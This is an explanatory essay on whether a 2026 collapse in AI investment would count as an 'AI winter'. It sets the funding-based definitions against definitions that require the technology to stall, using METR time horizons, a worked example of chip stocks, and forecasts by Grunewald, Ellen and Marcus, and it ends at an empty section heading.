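# Whether an AI investment bust would amount to a capability winter

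## What an AI winter is and how AI development is paid for

An AI winter is a period of years when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. Histories of the field usually list two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and both came after AI systems fell short of their backers' expectations. In the autumn of 2026, the share prices of companies tied to AI dropped steeply. If a third winter follows, it will be unusual because AI systems were still improving quickly when the prices fell.

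### Where the phrase came from

Researchers were already using the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the main US scholarly society for the field, met in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives the transcript of a session there on the worry that expectations had run too high. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, opened with a worst case set five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military program, collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to drive. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project leads nowhere, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every AI start-up fails, big firms such as Texas Instruments lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott told the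 audience that some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, even in a milder form, but he wanted the field to guard against it.

In the transcript, nobody on the panel sets out the four-step chain reaction that later accounts usually give as the warning. In those accounts, pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, the press frightens funders, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. They credit the chain to Roger Schank of Yale and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, or sometimes to Schank and Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. Minsky wasn't on the panel, and his name comes up only because Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had been at a seminar with him that week.

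Schank dismissed the link through the press as "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried instead about large companies, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials near the Secretary of Defense, and government support to suffer as a result. John McDermott went through four kinds of false expectation that a customer might hold and could not see why disappointment in any of them would make funders withdraw. He thought they would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the military agency that paid for much American AI research, foresaw a shakeout among companies selling AI hardware and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). He expected government funding to hold steady or grow.

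The famous chain is therefore a later simplification. It still matters because a bust today would test its last step, the claim that funding cuts end research. In Drew McDermott's own scenario, by contrast, the vehicles fail first and funding is cut afterwards. Schank also described science suffering while money was plentiful. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, and Schank blamed the large sums offered to people who would build products instead. He warned that a field that went on like that would end up in the "dark ages" of the session's title. Even in 1984, people who knew the field well could imagine funding and progress moving in opposite directions.

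### Share prices, spending, chips and capability

Talk of an AI bust tends to run together four quantities that can move separately.

A share price is what investors will pay today for a claim on a company's future profits. Share prices can fall by a quarter in a few weeks without anyone canceling an order for chips. A fall eventually affects the business, because the company raises less money by selling new shares and lenders may become wary of it, but the size of the effect varies widely between companies.

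Yearly spending is the money companies pay out in a year. Much of it is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips inside them. An investment bust is a large and lasting fall in the money spent on AI, so a fall in share prices alone does not count as one.

The installed stock is all the AI chips in working order at a given time, no matter when their owners bought them. It supplies compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI systems.

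Capability is what the best AI systems can do. A capability winter is a period of years in which those systems stop improving or improve far more slowly than before.

Spending and stock are the pair that people most easily confuse. Spending is a flow, like water from a tap, and the stock is the level in the bath. The level rises as long as more comes in than drains out:

chips at year's end = chips at year's start − chips retired + chips bought

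A hypothetical company starts with 100,000 working chips. Each year, a tenth of the chips it held at the start of the year wear out or go out of use. New chips cost $30,000 each throughout. The company spends $1.8 billion in the first year and halves its budget in each of the next two years.

| Year | Spending on chips | Chips bought | Chips retired | Working chips at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
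| 1 | $1.8 billion | 60,000 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | $0.9 billion | 30,000 | 15,000 | 165,000 |
| 3 | $0.45 billion | 15,000 | 16,500 | 163,500 |

In the second year, spending falls by half, but the company's stock of working chips still grows by 10%. By the end of the third year, spending is down by three quarters, a clear bust, but the company still has 9% more working chips than before the cuts began.

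The example leaves out improvements in chips and the cost of running them. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so half the budget buys more than half the compute it used to. But chips also need electricity and staff, and an owner who can't pay for those may have to switch some off, at least until a buyer takes them over. In the example, the stock grew by 50% in the first year, by 10% in the second and hardly at all in the third. If better AI depends on ever more compute, rather than a large fixed amount, progress slows long before the stock shrinks.

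Capability depends on more than the stock of chips. Researchers find methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is known as algorithmic progress, and a company can keep finding them even if its stock of chips stops growing.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

In 1984 the panel worried about funding from a military agency and a few dozen corporations. AI development now costs far more, and private companies pay for most of it. These companies fall into roughly three groups.

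Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. They build most of the big data centers and pay for them with profits from their older businesses (advertising, online retail, software, ordinary cloud services) and, increasingly, with borrowed money. A hyperscaler can keep building through a bad year if its managers want to, because its older businesses bring in cash from customers who may have no interest in AI.

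Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips, have no older business to support them. They finance much of their growth with loans, often using the chips or their customers' rental contracts as collateral. They must repay these loans even if demand falls, so they are more vulnerable when lenders become less willing to lend.

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the leading models. They get money from investors, who buy stakes in them, and from customers, who pay for subscriptions or according to usage. Anthropic has also turned to the stock market, with a public offering that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) called a blockbuster. A laboratory that spends more than its customers bring in needs continued investment, and this is the most direct way a change in investor sentiment could affect research.

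These groups also pay one another. Laboratories rent chips from hyperscalers and neoclouds, hyperscalers rent from neoclouds, and some hyperscalers own large stakes in laboratories that are their customers. Adding up everyone's announced spending can therefore count the same dollar more than once, and financial trouble at one company can spread to others.

The money pays for salaries, data, electricity and compute. The compute is used for three kinds of work: training, research experiments and serving users. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, first on an enormous body of text and other data and then on many scored attempts at tasks. Staff run research experiments, mostly smaller than a full training run, to find out which methods are worth using in the next one, and many of these experiments lead nowhere. Serving users means running the finished model each time someone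 sends it a request. Within limits, the same chips can do any of these jobs, so a laboratory short of money has to decide how to use its existing chips as well as whether to buy more. Serving users is the job that brings in revenue immediately.

### Measuring what the systems can do

Of the four quantities, capability is the hardest to measure. Once a model answers nearly every question on an ordinary test correctly, scores level off even if the technology keeps improving. Detecting a capability winter therefore requires a measure on which models still have room to improve.

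The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating a model by the length of task it can complete, with length meaning the time a skilled person needs. They called this the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Staff collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. They pay professionals to do most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. The AI system then makes six independent attempts at each task, and staff check the results for cheating. Finally they fit a curve for the chance of success against the human time. In its usual form the curve is

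p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction comes to one half. The horizon for 80% success is always shorter; if β were 1, it would be a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a competent newcomer to the project two hours. Somebody who already knows the code would be quicker, and the AI system itself usually finishes much faster than a person would. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds vary from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

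In the 2025 paper, the best systems, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026, with a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that put the horizon at about a working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon is now more than twenty times o3's, though the two figures are based on different sets of tasks.

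The absolute values of METR's time horizons are uncertain, but their growth rate is more reliable, at least for the earlier data. In May 2026 METR warned that its old tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours, and the human times for the new ones are mostly estimates, as Faisal reports. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for the uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. He could not rule out one source of error, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Spotting a stall depends mainly on the growth rate, so the horizons are still fairly useful for that purpose.

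However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were scarcely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was relatively easy to achieve, which matters when interpreting a change in the doubling time.

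A bigger reservation concerns the kind of work METR's chart measures. METR's update included a few tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. METR's researchers found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. He also cites the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate. Naam put it at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times higher. Since customers pay for real work, investors could reasonably lose patience with AI's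 earnings during a year in which METR's chart kept climbing on schedule.

That possibility leaves two questions open. If spending on AI collapses while the best systems keep improving, is that an AI winter, or does the term apply only if the technology stalls too? And would a large, lasting fall in spending cause the technology to stall?

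## The view that a collapse of funding is itself a winter

The simplest view is that a collapse in AI funding is itself a winter, because a winter is a decline in a field's budget and reputation. On this view, whether a winter has started depends on funding, regardless of how well models score on benchmarks.

Ordinary usage of the term "AI winter" supports this view. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) defines AI winters as "periods of disillusionment and scarce research funding for AI". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists disappointment, loss of confidence and reduced funding as features of a winter. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the fullest description: research money runs out, companies stop investing and close their pilot projects, researchers keep the term "AI" out of their proposals, and articles appear on why the technology failed. All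 of this could happen while AI systems kept improving.

The words "disillusionment" and "disappointment" suggest a cause. In Mitchell's account, progress stalls first, and then enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up. A defender of the funding view can accept that history and still define a winter without reference to its cause, much as economists call a long fall in output a recession whether a banking crisis or a pandemic caused it.

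### Counting money and counting progress

A definition of an AI winter is more useful if people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it applies, and progress is hard for them to agree on. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, CEO Sam Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented the backlash as support for Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI. Yet GPT-5 had a longer time horizon on METR's measure than OpenAI's earlier o3.

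Evidence about usefulness is just as hard to interpret. A survey by MIT researchers that summer produced a famous figure of 95%. Senator reports it as the share of companies' generative AI pilots that are failing, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* reports it as the share of companies getting no return from their pilots. Some readers of the survey think its 5% success rate is a share of all the companies questioned, including any that never ran a pilot.

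Dollars are easier to count for past spending, but recent financing complicates the count. The same Bulletin article describes how Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its own balance sheet. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, was investing $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy Nvidia's chips.

Figures for planned spending are less reliable than figures for money already spent. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) estimates that 190 gigawatts of planned data centers, at $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt, would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but those inputs give a total of about $15 trillion to $19 trillion. Zitron also rejects a Bloomberg estimate of $3 trillion. Money is the better yardstick only if it is measured by what companies have paid out, not what they have announced.

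### Who feels the loss of money

The effects of a funding collapse on researchers also support calling it a winter. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications. Job seekers in her position experienced a winter regardless of what laboratories were discovering.

Researchers today may be more exposed. Senator notes that large models need so much infrastructure that many researchers have moved from universities to companies, so their jobs now depend on corporate budgets. He also counted the papers at the main American AI conference whose titles mentioned large language models, the technology behind chatbots. There was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Money was only part of the attraction, since ChatGPT had also given researchers something new to study. Still, a field that grew this fast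 could also shrink quickly, because students choosing a subject would notice a weak job market before they noticed benchmark results.

Political attention is also tied to the boom. In 2023 Marcus worried that the American government was basing its China policy and its reluctance to regulate at home on the premise that generative AI would change the world. A crash would make politicians less confident in that premise even if the models kept getting better. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked readers of an online forum how their plans would change if the industry crashed. One reader proposed using the lull in the industry's lobbying to lock in regulation, such as controls on large models and international treaties.

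These are good reasons to care about a funding collapse, but they don't settle whether to call it a winter. They also depend on how deep the collapse is and how long it lasts.

### How deep and how long

In 2023, Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, held that a proper winter must always include reduced funding as well as reduced interest. Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI and gave that a 5% chance by 2030, while joking that a blog post does little to make such an estimate robust.

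Grunewald's definition is clear, but some odd cases can qualify as winters under it. The company in the earlier example halved its spending and still ended the year with more working chips. If the whole industry did the same, it would be in a winter by this definition. The dot-com crash is also an obvious challenge to the definition.

A percentage threshold is also easier to reach after a steep rise. Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mainly on AI data centers. A 50% cut would leave $360 billion, or an average of $90 billion each. In late 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put big technology companies' annual spending on AI chips and data centers at $72 billion to $125 billion each. The cut would therefore return these four roughly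 to the previous year's level, which commentators at the time called a bubble.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA used a different threshold for a winter in 1984. In the panel transcript published by McDermott and colleagues, he treated a return to the conditions of four or five years earlier as milder than a winter. By that standard, neither a single bad year for today's hyperscalers nor the spending cut that many investors expect would come close to a winter. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which 52% of fund managers thought at least one of the largest AI infrastructure providers would announce such a cut within six months.

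Grunewald's 5% also depends on assumptions about the technology. Grunewald reasoned that earlier winters came from AI's failure to produce impressive results, that current systems were impressive and already widely used, and that any new winter would most likely begin when they stopped becoming more useful. Self-driving cars, Grunewald pointed out, had missed every deadline, yet investment in them seemed hardly to have fallen. Grunewald considered regulation, accidents, wars and recessions less likely causes of a winter. Anyone who thinks investors could easily leave over debt or interest rates should put the chance of a 50% fall higher than Grunewald did.

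In 2024 Ellen gave a much higher probability, 80% or more, to a more loosely defined event, a large fall in AI investment within five years together with a crash in AI companies' share prices, with both lasting at least three months. "I think we are heading for an AI winter," Ellen wrote, arguing that the industry couldn't go on investing more than $600 billion a year for relatively little revenue and no profit at the major laboratories. Ellen later raised the probability to 90% and then returned it to 80%. That is sixteen times the other forecast, but the two are hard to compare because Ellen never said how large a "large" fall had to be.

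A three-month dip in spending would have few of the effects that make a funding collapse worth calling a winter. The two winters that histories usually list lasted about six years each, whereas a late delivery of chips could depress spending for a single financial quarter. A laboratory with a year's cash could get through a dip that short without dismissing anyone, and a doctoral student might not notice it.

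Ellen's three months was a minimum, more useful for scoring the forecast than for describing a winter. Ellen also thought that within 20 years technology companies could automate major sectors of physical work and put humanity on a path to extinction. So Ellen's winter was an interruption in funding, after which the technology could become more dangerous than before.

### A bust as a verdict on the technology

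The view as described so far doesn't depend on why funding collapses. A stronger form holds that funding usually collapses because AI has disappointed the people paying for it. A bust would then reflect a judgment, by people with a great deal to lose, that the technology has fallen short, and funding would be an indirect measure of capability.

History partly supports this view. Mitchell and Senator both trace the winter of the late 1980s to the brittleness of expert systems, which failed when a case fell outside their rules. But *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarizes a different account by the computer scientist James Hendler. He blamed earlier cuts in American government funding, researchers who "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry, and a steep fall in hardware prices that upset the existing order in research, none of which is clearly a failure of the technology.

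An essay from November 2025 makes the modern argument. Its premise is that AI companies' valuations depend on enormous growth, which current products can't deliver. Companies had already spent three years looking for uses for the models they had, so large new revenue would have to come from better models. Improving the models depended mainly on scaling, or using ever more compute, and the essay finds each form of scaling close to its limit. Suitable text for the first stage of training would run out around 2028, and giving a finished model more compute for each answer makes every answer cost more.

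That leaves the second stage, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. For this, the essay relies on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a gain as large as the step between numbered GPT models would take about a million times more of this training. The early increases added little to total compute because this stage began as a tiny part of it. Once the two stages use equal compute, say one unit each, a tenfold increase in the second multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 9, to 101 units.

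A year later, the prediction about capability looks poor, since METR's time horizons have kept growing fast. Supporters of the verdict argument should be more troubled that share prices fell even though models improved, because the essay treated better models as the way to avoid a bust. Its fallback claim, that even continued improvement might not justify the valuations, has held up better, but it concerns prices rather than capability.

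### Marcus on profits and on capability

Marcus has made both kinds of claim for years, with different results. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published in August 2023, he warned that valuations assumed trillion-dollar markets while revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. He wrote that OpenAI might struggle to justify a valuation of $29 billion and that rival start-ups might collapse. He soon added that because the companies all used similar methods and data, none would have a lasting technical advantage, or "moat", and price wars would eat up their profits.

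The warning about revenue was wrong on any timescale an investor would care about. Marcus noted in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (October 2026) that OpenAI had cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion. The cut alone was many times the whole industry's rumored revenue in 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 13, 2026), he conceded that valuations had held up far longer than he expected.

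Marcus predicted competition more accurately. According to 龙's *“AI空头”思考*, a Chinese report of a podcast from September 2026, he said that no company now keeps a lead for more than two weeks, and that the price of processing a given amount of text has fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years. He also maintains that OpenAI, Anthropic and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nscale have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic, which he attributes to subsidies. If he is right, he also predicted profits more accurately than Grunewald, who expected ChatGPT and similar products to make money within a year or two of 2023.

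Marcus's argument about profits would be just as strong if the models were excellent. A thousandfold fall in price is probably due in good part to engineers getting the same work out of less compute, and rivals can catch up within weeks only because the methods work for them too.

On November 16, Marcus (2026) declared in *Game over, man?* that the bubble had finally popped. He expected Nvidia to stop financing its customers now that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left, and he cited the lack of a competitive moat and the midterm elections. He didn't cite stalled models. He also doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares that week. A week later, Croucher (2026) reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Anthropic had completed the largest public offering ever and that Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had meanwhile had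 its worst week since 2020. Marcus may yet be right about share prices, but investors were still funding a leading laboratory during the panic.

His claims about capability have held up less well. In 2023 he wrote that models invented facts, behaved differently from month to month and couldn't reliably use outside tools, and he saw no concrete reason to expect solutions soon. He later told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In the 2026 podcast he still held that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024. But he said systems were now improving because of code interpreters, which let a model run programs, and the software that organizes the model's work. Code interpreters are outside tools, so he was now crediting progress to something he had said models couldn't reliably use.

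Marcus's complaint about reliability is stronger. In November 2026 he still found the systems poor at following instructions, and he said that they might be improving, but not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Ramez Naam's low estimates of the time horizon on real work give him some support. But improving too slowly to justify the investment is a much weaker charge than being a "dud". In September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called the laboratories' work "irreversible and incredibly dangerous", which is hard to reconcile with calling the technology a dud, although unreliable software can do plenty of harm.

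The events that set off the selling in 2026 don't look much like a judgment on the models either. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, tied the fall in early November to voters' support for limits on data centers. Croucher points to high interest rates and reads the later fall as a judgment on how companies finance AI. He cites a European Central Bank warning that a debt-funded boom can end in losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. In September, the Nasdaq slipped 147 points after executives of AI companies said that development of the technology should slow down, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

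## The view that a winter requires the technology to stall

The opposing view is that a field isn't in a winter while its technology keeps improving, however much money leaves it. Erich Grunewald's *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023) counted any 50% fall in yearly investment as a winter, and the commenter titotal objected. The dot-com crash would probably qualify, titotal wrote, but nobody calls the years from 2002 to 2010 an "internet winter", because use of the internet kept growing. The commenter put the chance of a 50% fall in AI investment above 30%, against Grunewald's 5%, but thought people would find it unfair to call such a fall a winter.

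Grunewald largely agreed, accepting that investment could halve without a "real winter worthy of the name". The post was a reply to William Eden, who had forecast a winter, and Grunewald had chosen a loose definition to show that a winter was unlikely even by that standard.

Another reader brought up cryptocurrency, where investment and practical use had both fallen. People do talk about a "crypto winter", so the word seems to describe more than a fall in investment. According to a commentary from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, spending on computing infrastructure reached about 1% of GDP by 2000. It then shrank relative to the economy for 25 years, but hardly anyone would call that a computing winter.

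The internet and cryptocurrency examples are about use, though, and a technology can keep spreading long after it has stopped improving. They show that a fall in investment isn't enough for a winter, but not that a winter also requires a technical stall.

titotal also described the reverse case, an "AI autumn". Money keeps coming in at a steady rate and lots of people use AI for the things it does well, but advances slow down significantly, some problems prove intractable and the hype fades. titotal thought this very likely and believed that self-driving cars had already been through it.

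### Four combinations of money and progress

Writers define AI winters differently. Glover's *What Is AI Winter?* defines one as a time when funding and public interest decline. *AI Winter Sets In*, a Halloween piece, describes a nightmare in which both funding dries up and progress stalls.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo comes close to the view that a winter requires a stall in a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*. He put the cost of the largest training run of 2020 at $3 million to $5 million and said it had since grown about 300-fold. Another 300-fold rise would bring the cost to as much as $500 billion in 2030, which technology companies couldn't afford. If AI hadn't transformed the economy by then, he expected "a bit of an AI winter". In his scenario, spending reaches a limit but doesn't have to fall.

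| Investment | Capability | Description | Candidate example | Tests that call it a winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stalls | Backers leave and the best systems stop improving | AI after the expert-systems bust of the late 1980s (disputed) | Funding, joint, stall |
| Falls | Advances | Companies fail and building slows, but the systems get better | The internet after 2000 | Funding |
| Holds | Stalls | An "AI autumn" of steady money and few advances | Self-driving cars, as titotal saw them in 2023 | Stall |
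| Holds | Advances | A boom, or ordinary growth | AI from 2023 to the middle of 2026 | None |

If only share prices fall, the field remains in the bottom row. The funding test and the joint test give different results only for the second row, where AI would be if spending collapsed but the models kept improving.

Self-driving cars are a poor example of steady funding, though Grunewald also used them as one. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies that the Chinese site Huxiu republished from the WeChat account 动察Beating, puts funding for the field at $11.1 billion in 2021 and $1.7 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars, a fall of about 85%. Funding in the first 11 months of 2026 was $18.7 billion, well above the old peak. These totals cover the funding rounds in one database, so they may miss money that parent companies spent from their own budgets.

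Self-driving technology kept advancing while funding fell. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, but in June of that year General Motors began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, three years later than it had promised. Investors were more selective when they returned, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, took 68% of the money raised between 2024 and 2026. The field had a winter of a couple of years on the funding test, but probably had none on the joint test, which also requires the technology to stall.

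The same study suggests that such episodes are common within branches of AI but rare for AI as a whole. 动察Beating, which built the database, made 84 year-on-year comparisons of funding for individual branches and found that it fell by more than half in 14. The largest annual fall in total private AI investment since 2013 was 22%, in 2022. Money that left computer vision or office automation mostly went to another kind of AI. That may be harder next time because so much of the money is now in companies developing the leading models, which raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $294.2 billion in the first 11 months of 2026.

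### A technology that outlives its financiers

Several writers expect AI to keep advancing through an investment bust. Croucher, in Newsweek, argues that the technology can thrive even as many of the companies financing it falter. He hopes that more selective investors will favor applications that pay for themselves, and he quotes an investment manager who thinks slower spending would make the boom last longer. But he warns that the damage would go much deeper if falling valuations turned into a credit problem, and that a long crash could cut off funding for promising start-ups as well as speculative ones.

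*Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) is more emphatic. Cahn wrote on November 30 that investors had sold because spending on data centers had become unsustainable, but that "CapEx and AI are not the same thing". Over the previous six months, he wrote, AI systems had become good at designing chips and circuit boards and able to do battery research at the level of someone with a doctorate. He also reported that some companies that build products on AI models found that all their test results improved when they switched to the newest model.

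Cahn is an early-stage investor who benefits if people keep believing in young AI companies, and some of his evidence comes from demonstrations he attended. But he also warns, against his own interest, that many AI start-ups will have to raise money at a much lower valuation or go bankrupt. Software companies survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff, but AI start-ups have few staff to cut and spend nearly all their money on chips, so they can't wait out a downturn.

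Both men wrote a few weeks after share prices began to fall, before any large fall in spending had appeared. They make a good case that models can improve while investors are selling, but they could not yet observe what happens to the models when laboratories have to buy fewer chips.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives a better reason to think that a bust needn't begin with the technology. He argues in *Bubble Politics* that many AI investments depend on incompatible futures. Either a few countries will run AI services for the whole world, or every country will need its own data centers, yet investors have put money into both. Likewise, if the developers of the leading models capture most of the revenue, companies that sell products built on those models will suffer, and vice versa. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, some investors will have to sell at a loss, even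 if AI turns out to be as important as everyone hoped. Their money may move to other AI companies, but nervous investors may also take money out of AI altogether.

### Whether scarcity would help

Some supporters of this view even expect a bust to improve the technology. Diehl, in *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, thinks that making models bigger is reaching its limits and that a collapse would be the best thing for AI development.

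The economic version comes from Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, whose New York Times essay reappeared in shortened form as DT Next's *Course correction*. Frey relies on directed technical change, the tendency of inventors to look for ways to save whatever has become scarce. Businesses developed more efficient engines during the energy crisis of the 1970s. After the Mississippi flood of 1927 drove up to four-fifths of families out of some counties, landlords there turned to tractors faster than landlords in neighboring counties. Similarly, AI companies short of money would build models that need fewer chips and less power. Frey's modern example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that worked around American limits on chip exports. He adds in the fuller text, reposted by Low (2025) in *Why A Bursting Bubble Would Make AI More Effective, Productive*, that DeepSeek's models did about as well as Western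 ones on many benchmarks with a small fraction of the compute.

The flood is a weak precedent because scarcity sped up landlords' adoption of existing tractors in those counties, not the invention of new machines.

DeepSeek is stronger evidence that scarcity drives efficiency, but Epoch AI's commentary places it within a longer trend. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance had already been falling by a factor of about three each year over the past decade, even as spending on compute grew more than a thousandfold. Researchers evidently look for efficiency even when they have plenty of chips, since a better method lets them train a stronger model on the same hardware.

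Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide the most direct test. They started from an earlier estimate that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs only

C / f(C)

then f(C) is the efficiency gain. The team removed or replaced newer components in small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. All the changes they tested came to less than a tenfold gain, and published estimates for other changes brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

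Most of the rest seems to come from changes for which f grows with C. The largest is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain was about 350-fold. The switch and a better split of compute between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

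This counts against the scarcity argument, because a researcher with few chips gets less out of a method like the transformer and may not notice how good it is, since its advantage looks minor in a small test. However, the large figures are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the study stops at 2023. A bust also wouldn't cut laboratories' budgets to 2012 levels. A company that kept its chips running would keep its existing gains and lose only the further gains that come with growth.

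*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that efficiency has improved 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, that is about 8-fold against 98-fold. Frey's side can reasonably reply that a lasting limit on compute might turn research toward methods suited to small runs. Laboratories had less reason to look for such methods while their budgets were growing, so the slower gains at small scale may understate what is possible. Scarcity would probably change what researchers look for, but there is little evidence that it would speed up their progress overall.

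The benefit of cheap surplus chips would also be limited. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, contrasts the telecom company WorldCom, whose fraud left behind fiber-optic cable that people still use, with cryptocurrency, which left almost nothing. AI chips fall in between. Frey (2025) points out that AI hardware loses value faster than dot-com-era equipment did, and in the Times essay calls the chips "fast-obsolete". A university or start-up that buys them cheaply has a few good years to use them. The sale also changes who owns the chips without adding to the installed stock, so it does more to help poorer groups catch up than to advance the best systems.

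The two hopes also conflict. If a bust floods the market with cheap chips, compute becomes less scarce relative to researchers' time, so researchers have less incentive to economize on compute.

### Why the label matters for policy

Leicht's essay, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, explains why the choice of test for a winter has consequences beyond terminology. Most experts on policy for advanced AI earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than expected. If share prices collapse and politicians conclude that AI was a bubble, those experts could lose that credibility even though their predictions about the technology were correct.

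Leicht expects four effects. People who urged governments to take AI seriously would lose credibility. Opponents of government support for the industry, such as environmentalists, copyright holders and unions, would treat the losses as proof they were right. Policies against catastrophic risks would lose support because they depend on politicians believing that AI will become very powerful. Populist attacks on AI would become more attractive, since the people who might have answered them would seem to have been wrong. This makes a slump look like a less promising time to lock in regulation, at least rules for future systems. Politicians might well regulate, but in response to electricity bills or job losses.

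All this assumes that progress would survive the bust. Leicht argues that the big developers are fairly well protected, that many of their staff care about more than money, and that companies have already committed most of the funding for the next few years' data centers. The last point is the weakest, because a company in trouble can delay or renegotiate its commitments.

Leicht's advice is awkward for anyone who wants to insist on the joint test. An expert who tells politicians after a crash that only the investments failed, and that the technical trend continues, may be correct. But Leicht thinks saying so publicly and repeatedly would be a mistake, because it would remind people of the expert's earlier enthusiasm, and that the expert would do better to keep quiet until the conversation picks up again. If Leicht is right, anyone who wants to separate the two meanings of "winter" should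 do so before a crash.

### The trouble with the historical winters

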